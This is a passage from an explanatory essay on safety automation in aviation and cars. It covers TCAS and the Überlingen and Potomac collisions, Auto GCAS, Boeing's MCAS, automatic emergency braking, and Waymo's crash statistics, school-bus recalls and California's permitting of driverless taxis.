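The rules should have made clear to the pilot whether to follow TCAS or the controller. But the BFU's list of causes, reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, includes international and national rules on TCAS that were incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright, a pilot who runs a website of accident case studies, notes that American rules already gave TCAS priority, while those of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, did not address the conflict. The same kind of conflict had nearly caused a collision in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board came within about 35 feet of each other after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that contradicted TCAS.

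The BFU argued that the only procedure TCAS allows after an instruction is to follow it, FlightGlobal reported. ICAO changed its procedures accordingly in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. That exception lets pilots respond to dangers TCAS doesn't take into account, such as a mountain.

Engineers then changed the software so it could reverse its instructions in more cases where one aircraft follows another up or down. They also replaced the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because pilots sometimes responded to the old phrase by moving the wrong way.

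The BFU found that Skyguide's management had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times of night while the other rested. A software change would not have put a second controller at the desk. Skyguide was the most heavily criticised party, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, and it accepted that it had not been running its training and safety management properly.

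### The last 900 feet

As the TCAS table shows, the system gives no instructions to aircraft near the ground. On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, 278 feet above sea level. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, published its findings in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

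About 20 seconds before the collision, the jet's TCAS sounded the alert "Traffic, traffic". Airlines train pilots not to manoeuvre on that alert alone, and it does not include the other aircraft's position. To find out where to search, the crew would have had to look down at a display during a turning approach at night. They noticed the helicopter about one second before impact. TCAS gave no instruction after the first alert because it suppresses instructions when a descending aircraft is less than 900 feet above the ground. The helicopter had no built-in collision-avoidance system.

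The designers had good reason to set the limit, because in early versions aircraft waiting on the ground to take off triggered instructions in the cockpits of aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which could reduce these false alarms, but nobody adjusted the limit.

The NTSB simulated the accident with a newer system, ACAS Xa. With the system's existing altitude limit, the jet's crew would have received their first alert about eight seconds earlier, but still no instruction. When the investigators let the system issue instructions down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 per cent. The simulations are strong evidence about this one encounter, but they do not show how often a system with a lower limit would interrupt a safe landing. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether it could lower the limit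 safely.

Bainbridge's complaint that operators are left with the tasks nobody could automate fits this accident better than any other in this section. Below 900 feet, the two crews had to avoid each other by looking out of the window, against city lights. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported having the jet in sight, but the NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified it. A single controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. He told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots had pressed the radio switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words.

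The investigators faulted the helicopter's crew for failing to keep clear of the jet, the tower team for its handling of the traffic, and the Army for not teaching its pilots how far off their altimeters could be. But they put the FAA first, because it had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failed to review it regularly. Controllers had repeatedly raised concerns. From October 2021 to December 2024, an airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile and 400 feet of each other near the airport an average of 390 times a month, according to aircraft-tracking data. Many of these encounters would have been legal and uneventful, since pilots may fly close to traffic they can see. But the FAA had the data, and its officials acknowledged at the hearing that they had missed the signs of danger.

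### Pulling up at the last moment

Bainbridge also warned that people lose skills they no longer practise, so an operator who has only watched the machine may be out of practice when he has to take over. This is still a concern in small aircraft. In *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, Walsh (2026) reports an American safety committee's warning that reliance on the autopilot and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal accidents. CFIT, or controlled flight into terrain, means flying a working aircraft into the ground.

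Fighter pilots also fly into the ground, but for other reasons. A hard turn can drain blood from the brain and knock the pilot out, or he may be so intent on a target that he loses track of his height. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain. The Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, to prevent such crashes.

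Auto GCAS continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could pull up in time, the system rolls it upright, pulls the nose up at about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. The pilot does not have to do anything but can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

Auto GCAS waits until the last moment because fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that intervened sooner would get in their way. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that runs its fighters, requires that Auto GCAS activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. The late timing also means that the system displaces little human judgement, because a conscious pilot who knew where the ground was would usually have pulled up already.

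The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, puts the count at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so the difference may be one more rescue. To count a rescue, someone has to judge that the pilot would not have recovered alone, which is obvious in some cases. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up.

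The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. This is the developer's own figure, and confirming it would require counting the crashes that happened anyway as well as the rescues. Still, other forces seem convinced. The US Navy will begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, and Israel's F-16s will get it soon, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

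### MCAS

The software on the Boeing 737 MAX also took the controls. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) describes the pressure on Boeing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. In response, Boeing gave the 737 larger engines, which had to sit further forward and tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down, so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s.

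A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157 (Insurance Journal, *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for ‘Horrific Culmination’ of Failures*, 2020). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that in each crash a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, had failed. Its false readings led MCAS to put the aircraft into a dive that the pilots could not counteract.

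Boeing's engineers designed MCAS to use only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so it could not detect a false reading by comparing the two. They also allowed it to act repeatedly. When the pilots used their switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS stopped, but it pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor still gave a high reading.

The engineers counted on the pilots to deal with a failure, and the safety analysis assumed that a crew would recognise the problem and begin to respond within about four seconds. But in 2012, years before the first crash, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*.

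Boeing then made the pilots' task harder by leaving MCAS out of their manual. This helped keep retraining short, a selling point for airlines that already flew the 737. FAA staff agreed to the omission without knowing how powerful the system had become during development. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the House committee accused Boeing of concealing MCAS from pilots.

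The FAA was supposed to catch such errors, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Congress had encouraged this kind of delegation. JURIST lists "conflicted representation" and Boeing's influence over its regulator among the committee's five main factors.

The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan, but its main engineering criticisms do not depend on its politics. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once for each event.

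Pilots could also override MCAS, by cutting the power to the motor that moved the tail, so an override does not explain why Auto GCAS saves pilots while MCAS caused fatal crashes. One difference is that fighter pilots know Auto GCAS is there and what it does, while the Lion Air crew had to work out why their aircraft kept diving without ever having heard of MCAS. The Ethiopian Airlines crew knew about MCAS because Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions after the first crash. They cut the power, but could not turn the tail back by hand at the speed they were flying. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

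The danger of a mistaken activation also depends on which way the system moves the aircraft. Auto GCAS makes the aircraft pull up, which is usually harmless unless another aircraft is just above. MCAS pushes the nose down, so if it activates wrongly soon after take-off, it sends the aircraft towards the ground. A system whose mistakes are this dangerous needs much better evidence before it acts, but Boeing let MCAS act on data from one sensor.

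### Who gets the blame

In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the crews had in some cases not completely followed the procedures. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that people in the crews' position, who operate an automated system, may take the blame for its failures despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

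Her idea applies most clearly to the Lion Air crew, since Boeing relied on them as a safeguard but withheld the information they needed to act as one. It fits the Tupolev's commander less well because he had the TCAS instruction and chose not to follow it, although the people who wrote contradictory rules share the responsibility. Elish's argument is compatible with operators making mistakes. Whether blame is misplaced depends on what the person knew, what they could have done and how long they had.

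The Skyguide controller's responsibility is harder to judge, because he noticed the danger late but his managers had accepted that he would be working alone. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four other Skyguide employees of negligent homicide.

Bainbridge explains why a person left to supervise a machine is likely to fail, and Elish explains why that person then gets the blame. Both arguments may apply equally to the remote staff who assist driverless taxis. They have little relevance to Auto GCAS, which does not rely on the pilot to step in if it fails.

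Blame can also fall on a mid-level employee. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about 2.5 billion dollars to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors brought only one person to trial, a former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

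## Automatic braking and driverless taxis compared with human drivers

Cars now have some of the same kinds of automation as aircraft. Automatic emergency braking takes over briefly when a driver is about to hit something, much as Auto GCAS does for a fighter pilot, while driverless taxis replace the driver entirely. The evidence is better for cars than for aircraft because cars crash often enough for researchers to compare crash rates.

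### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic braking system uses sensors such as cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision, and applies the brakes if the driver has not, according to Claims Journal's *US to Require New Cars to Have Emergency Braking Systems by 2029* (2024). The calculation resembles the one in TCAS. A car travelling at 40 mph, 88 feet behind a stationary lorry, will hit it in 1.5 seconds. Hard braking on a dry road stops the car in about 70 feet, so braking at once prevents the crash. A driver who takes a second to react travels 59 feet before braking, which leaves only 29 feet in which to stop.

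In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared cars that had collision warnings, with or without automatic braking, with similar cars that had neither. A warning alone reduced the rate of crashes into the vehicle in front by 27 per cent, and a warning combined with automatic braking reduced it by 50 per cent. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, also uses the figure of about 50 per cent, but points out that such crashes are only about a quarter of all crashes. Automatic braking of this kind would therefore prevent roughly one crash in eight. Cicchino later found that systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter, but made no difference on unlit roads at night.

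The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, decided in May 2024 to require automatic braking on all new cars and light trucks. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, brake for vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, and detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. That is under 1 per cent of American road deaths, partly because most new cars already had some form of the system.

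A senior official at NHTSA called automatic emergency braking "now mature enough" to require. The carmakers' trade association disagreed and sued in January 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA partly accepted the industry's view and proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that the systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The extension is still a proposal, though some of the trade press reported it as settled, and the 2029 date in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) stands until the agency adopts the change.

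Automatic braking can also stop a vehicle when nothing is in the way, an error that inattentive drivers rarely make. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, reports truckers' complaints that overpass shadows had set off the brakes. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle. Some of those trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. As with TCAS, designers have to balance earlier action against false alarms.

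### The 94 per cent claim

Supporters of driverless cars have often claimed that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes. If so, replacing drivers who drink, doze or look at their phones with machines might prevent nearly all crashes.

The 94 per cent figure comes from a short note by Santokh Singh that NHTSA published in 2015. It used a survey in which investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, they tried to identify one "critical reason", usually the last failure in the events leading to it. They assigned this reason to the driver in 94 per cent of cases, to the vehicle in 2 per cent and to the road or weather in another 2 per cent, and could not determine it in the rest. Singh warned that the critical reason was neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault.

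Because the method allows only one reason per crash, investigators tend to choose the last thing someone did before it. Suppose a driver glances at her satnav as she approaches a junction where a hedge has grown over the stop sign, and hits a crossing car. Investigators would probably record her inattention, but trimming the hedge, building a roundabout or fitting automatic brakes might also have prevented the crash. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, objected to the figure in 2022 because, she argued, it relieves everyone else of responsibility, including the people who design roads and vehicles.

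Even if drivers make an error in nearly every crash, a machine would not necessarily avoid those crashes. In 2020, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of IIHS reanalysed the same survey and found that a car could avoid about a third of the crashes just by seeing better than a person and never being drunk, asleep or ill. Many of the others involved choices, such as driving too fast for the conditions, and a driverless car will avoid those only if its designers put safety ahead of a quick journey.

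The 94 per cent figure also leaves out the times drivers did not crash. According to Waymo's summary of national data for 2022, American vehicles were in police-reported crashes 3.3 times per million miles, or about once every 300,000 miles. A vehicle driven 13,000 miles a year would be in about one crash every 23 years. To show that a machine is safer, researchers have to compare its crash rate with a human rate that is already low.

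### Matching the human benchmark

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the competitors' crash rates.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles driven without a person at the wheel, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96 per cent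 less frequent (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

These results depend on the human benchmark, which researchers had to correct for several mismatches between the human and taxi data. The first is that taxis do more of their driving in crowded city centres, where driving is more dangerous than in the suburbs. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and drive 80 per cent of their miles in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8, so a driverless taxi with a rate of 3 looks slightly worse. But if the taxi drives three-quarters of its miles in the centre, human drivers with the same mix of miles would have a rate of 5, and the taxi's rate is 40 per cent lower than that. Waymo makes this adjustment using crash and mileage records for small areas of each city.

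The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo used, and excludes freeways. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets where the taxis run.

Under-reporting requires a larger correction. A driver who dents another car may settle with its owner and never call the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor contact. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so researchers divide the human rate from police records by 0.68. In Waymo's latest data, its rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent lower than the corrected human rate of 3.77. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower, so the conclusion does not depend on the correction being accurate.

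Researchers also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers hit each other after driving 100 miles each, police record one crash over 200 miles of driving, although each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless taxi that crashes with a human-driven car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as those drivers, but would seem twice as dangerous if researchers compared it with one crash in 200 miles.

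The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the available mileage data are annual averages, and it includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo says it includes them because it wants to measure how its taxis affect current road safety. That is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, but someone choosing between a driverless taxi and a sober friend with a new car needs a different benchmark. Research by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo partly provides one. Waymo reports that, over 25 million miles, its taxis had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years. This comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for drunk drivers.

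Empty taxis have nobody inside to injure, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the reduction in injury crashes. Waymo counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including people outside the taxi. Airbags also go off whether or not the seats are occupied, and crashes with an airbag deployment were down by about as much as crashes with injuries.

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to the company's benchmarks. The counts in the top three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

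| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| – between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| – one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| – with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
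| – with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Three serious crashes is so few that chance could have kept the number low. At about the upper limit of the 95 per cent range, the underlying risk would produce nine such crashes over this distance, and Waymo's rate would still be about 85 per cent below the benchmark.

### The insurers' study

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, so an outside analysis is valuable. IIHS, whose member insurers pay for crashes, published one in July 2026, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It used reports that Waymo and other companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. To account for under-reporting by human drivers, it removed the driverless-car crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than raising the human crash rate to include unreported crashes.

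The researchers first removed hundreds of duplicate records, along with incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. They then decided whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, but not if somebody had complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22 per cent of the crashes passed this test. Waymo accounted for 89 of them, including 64 with no human supervising the car.

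Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles in the period, so their rate was

64 / 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles.

IIHS found Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles to be 68 per cent lower than the human rate in the same places, which implies a human rate of 1.28 / 0.32 = 4. The size of the reduction depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. If they had wrongly excluded as many driverless Waymo crashes as they included, Waymo's rate would be 2.56 and the reduction only 36 per cent, though an error that large seems unlikely. The rate of injury crashes, which are harder to overlook, was 81 per cent lower than for human drivers, almost the same reduction as on Waymo's own page.

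The results for individual cities are less consistent.

| City | All police-reportable crashes (IIHS, to 2024) | Injury crashes (Waymo, to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |

Waymo only began operating in Austin in 2024, so IIHS had few miles of data there, and one or two more crashes could have changed the result considerably. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss because Waymo had been carrying the public there since 2022. The two columns differ in their periods and matching methods, and IIHS also counts crashes that damaged only property. Waymo's cars may well avoid dangerous collisions in San Francisco while still having plenty of minor ones. Still, the 68 per cent average overstates the benefit IIHS found there.

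IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that these driverless cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. His researchers had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and the companies' own crash reports. They could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, a competitor with 50 police-reportable crashes in the same data.

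### Too few miles to compare deaths

Deaths are what people most want to know about, and they are the hardest outcome to compare. In 2024 about 1.2 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would produce

2.713 × 1.2 = 3.3 deaths.

Waymo cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and a second vehicle then struck and killed him. Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths, but its category for serious injuries and deaths contains three crashes, so at most three crashes in its comparison were fatal.

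Chance could easily explain the difference between two deaths and the expected 3.3. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as average traffic, there would be about a 37 per cent chance of seeing two deaths or fewer over this distance. Two deaths would be just as unsurprising if the cars were half as dangerous. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistical comparison. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was safer than human drivers. Waymo has driven nearly that far, with two deaths.

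The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis. It includes rural roads and freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds, and it counts deaths, whereas a fleet's record counts fatal crashes involving its vehicles. A two-car crash that kills one person adds one death to the national total but two vehicles to the number involved in fatal crashes.

The San Francisco and Tempe crashes belong in Waymo's count, even though other drivers appear to have caused them, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault. Excluding crashes that were not Waymo's fault would be fair only if the same were done for human drivers, and police data rarely make that possible.

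### The crashes that remain

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines fault using Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 12, someone hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. Waymo wrote the reports, but it would be hard to misreport who hit whom when the Waymo was stationary.

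Driverless cars can do little about other drivers running into them, which may be why rear-end crashes show the smallest reduction of any type in the table above. Automatic braking on the other cars would probably help more, so the two technologies complement each other here.

Most of the mistakes that Understanding AI attributed to Waymo involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it, but just over two minutes after it stopped, an SUV swerved to avoid it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck reported back pain.

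Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because it counts only crashes in which the company's vehicle made contact. The rule is fair, because police data also leave out human drivers who cause a crash without being hit. But the comparison misses some of the harm a badly placed car can do. If driverless cars stop in odd places more often than people do, the comparison will make them look safer than they are.

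NHTSA has also identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, in some cases by driving into active emergency scenes or blocking ambulances and firefighters. A delayed ambulance could lead to a death that doesn't appear in crash statistics. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo admitted that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, and NHTSA lists another recall over closed freeway construction zones. These faults were in the software of thousands of cars.

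### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8.30 in the morning. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), relies on video from the school and the car. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road through the gap in front of it. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

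In a statement quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, Waymo said its car was moving at under 6 mph when it hit the girl, and estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6, so if the estimate is right, the car's faster reaction made the impact much less severe. The Robot Report noted that Waymo's claim was difficult to verify because the company had not released a video.

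Waymo's estimate compares two drivers who both approach at 17 mph, but a careful person who saw children, a crossing guard and a line of parents' cars might have slowed down earlier. NHTSA questioned the approach speed in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. The car was within the legal limit of 25 mph, but a 15 mph limit had applied until about 40 feet before the point of impact.

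Waymo's own figures show how much those 2 mph could have mattered. The distance a car covers while braking is proportional to the drop in the square of its speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph therefore took

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253 units of distance,

while stopping completely from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. If the girl had appeared at the same distance and the car had braked equally hard, a Waymo doing 15 mph would have stopped just short of her. A similar calculation, using the slower reaction implied by Waymo's 14 mph estimate, suggests that the attentive human would have stopped in time from a little under 12 mph. These sums are rough, and they don't show that the car should have been going slower. They do show that the result depended on how Waymo had set the car to drive near schools, as well as on how quickly it could react.

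Crash statistics also cannot show a parent whether Waymo's engineers chose a sensible speed for a street outside a school at half past eight. They show that the fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do, and that its record with pedestrians is far better than the human benchmark. This crash counts as one of the few failures in that record.

### The school buses

In every American state, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after one drove around a bus in Georgia while students were getting off. The agency thought other incidents had probably occurred, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

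NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the fault. Waymo's software includes a feature that moves a car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. The feature worked acceptably until August 2025, when Waymo released a version that changed a different part of the program, which predicts what other road users will do. The software could then wrongly classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive it on to clear the road.

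Waymo detected the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. They updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, faster than any regulator could retrain that many human drivers. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and of no collisions. It formally recalled the software in December, after the update was complete.

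The violations continued even though Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district in Texas told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, though some may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The district also asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving and leaving. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that by 5 December the district knew of 20 violations in the school year, at least one of them after Waymo declared the problem fixed.

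An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. A bus had stopped on a wide Austin street to pick up students, with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car's software then sent one of the company's remote assistance workers the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

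Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four before the Waymo and one after it. The Waymo did better than all of them until a person intervened. Its software had requested help because it could not resolve the situation itself, so the incident does not show that Waymo should have left the decision to the software.

Bainbridge's warning about leftover tasks applies to these workers, who must also judge each case remotely from whatever the car's cameras transmit. The worker's mistaken "No" sent an empty taxi past children boarding a bus, whereas a mistaken "Yes" would only have kept it waiting for a minute. Waymo could have required a second opinion before a car drove on in such a case. The worker made the mistake, but the company decided how much would depend on one person's answer. If investigators blame only the worker, the case will be a good example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

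The NTSB began investigating another case of a Waymo vehicle passing a school bus in Austin after an incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a manufacturer's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said every car had the fix, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

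The period since March includes the summer holidays, when there are few school buses to pass. A citation also requires somebody to record the violation, and in Austin cameras on the buses recorded many of them. To test Waymo's claim that its cars outperform people, investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses its cars and human drivers encountered, as well as how often each drove past. NHTSA also intends to identify what caused the incidents after the fix. If more of them involved a wrong answer from a remote worker, the software update could have worked as Waymo described without stopping its cars from passing school buses.

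## Who decided that driverless taxis could run in California

When California let driverless taxis spread across San Francisco, nobody yet had enough data to know whether they crashed less often than human drivers. In August 2023 a state commission voted to let Waymo and its competitor Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour, over the objections of the city government. Eleven weeks later a different state agency took Cruise's driverless cars off the road. San Francisco's elected officials had no vote in either decision.

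### Two state agencies

A company needs two permits to run a driverless taxi service in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether the car can drive safely and approves the roads, hours and weather in which it may operate. The California Public Utilities Commission, better known for regulating electricity and water companies, licenses the passenger service and decides whether the company may charge fares. The governor appoints the five commissioners and the state senate confirms them, so voters influence them only indirectly.

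Cities have little say over either permit. The Los Angeles transport department asked the California Public Utilities Commission to let cities decide how many driverless taxis could operate and where. The commission replied in *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), its decision on Waymo, that state law gave it this authority, which it would not delegate. Cities could still enforce the traffic code and their own ordinances.

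The commission had decided in 2020 that its programme should protect passengers, make the benefits available to everyone (including disabled people), improve transport in poorer communities, and reduce emissions. It had declined to set performance targets until the industry was more mature. An applicant therefore needed little more than a DMV permit and a reasonable plan for keeping passengers safe.

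These rules made it very hard for San Francisco to object. When city officials protested in 2023 that the cars were not ready, the commission's staff ruled that a protest could not rest on policy objections or reopen an earlier order. The commission had considered it too early to set targets in 2020, and now the city was told that a company's application was the wrong place to ask for them. The commission invited the city to take part in a separate process for writing new rules, which would apply to the companies later.

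### San Francisco's evidence

The city's main complaint was that driverless cars stopped in the wrong places and got in the way of emergency crews. Between 29 May and 31 December 2022, people called 911 about 92 unplanned stops, most of them by Cruise cars. By August 2023 the city had received almost 600 incident reports, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a presentation to the commission. That is about one report for each car in the two fleets at the time.

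The fire department had logged 55 cases in which a driverless car interfered with its work, over a year and a half according to the local news site Mission Local, or six months according to the public radio station WQCS (2023). The city's presentation counted about 50 in 2023 alone, which fits the shorter period better. Some of the cars had driven through emergency tape or blocked the driveways of fire stations. In one case a Waymo crept towards a water line that firefighters had just charged, and police managed to put it into park. "It is not our job to babysit their vehicles," the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the commission.

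Human drivers also block fire engines, and the city had no figure for how often, so the 55 cases could not show that driverless cars were worse. They did show that a firefighter, who can shout at a human driver or wave him out of the way, may have to phone a remote worker to move a driverless car. The city argued that a fire can double in size in a minute.

San Francisco also claimed that both companies' cars had more injury crashes than average human drivers. This was its weakest argument, and the commission took it apart. The calculation for Waymo covered 1.9 million miles and seems to have rested on two crashes. In one of them another car had run into the back of a stationary Waymo, and in the other, by Waymo's account, its car had touched nothing. Both cars had a safety driver on board. Even taking the two crashes at face value, the rate is

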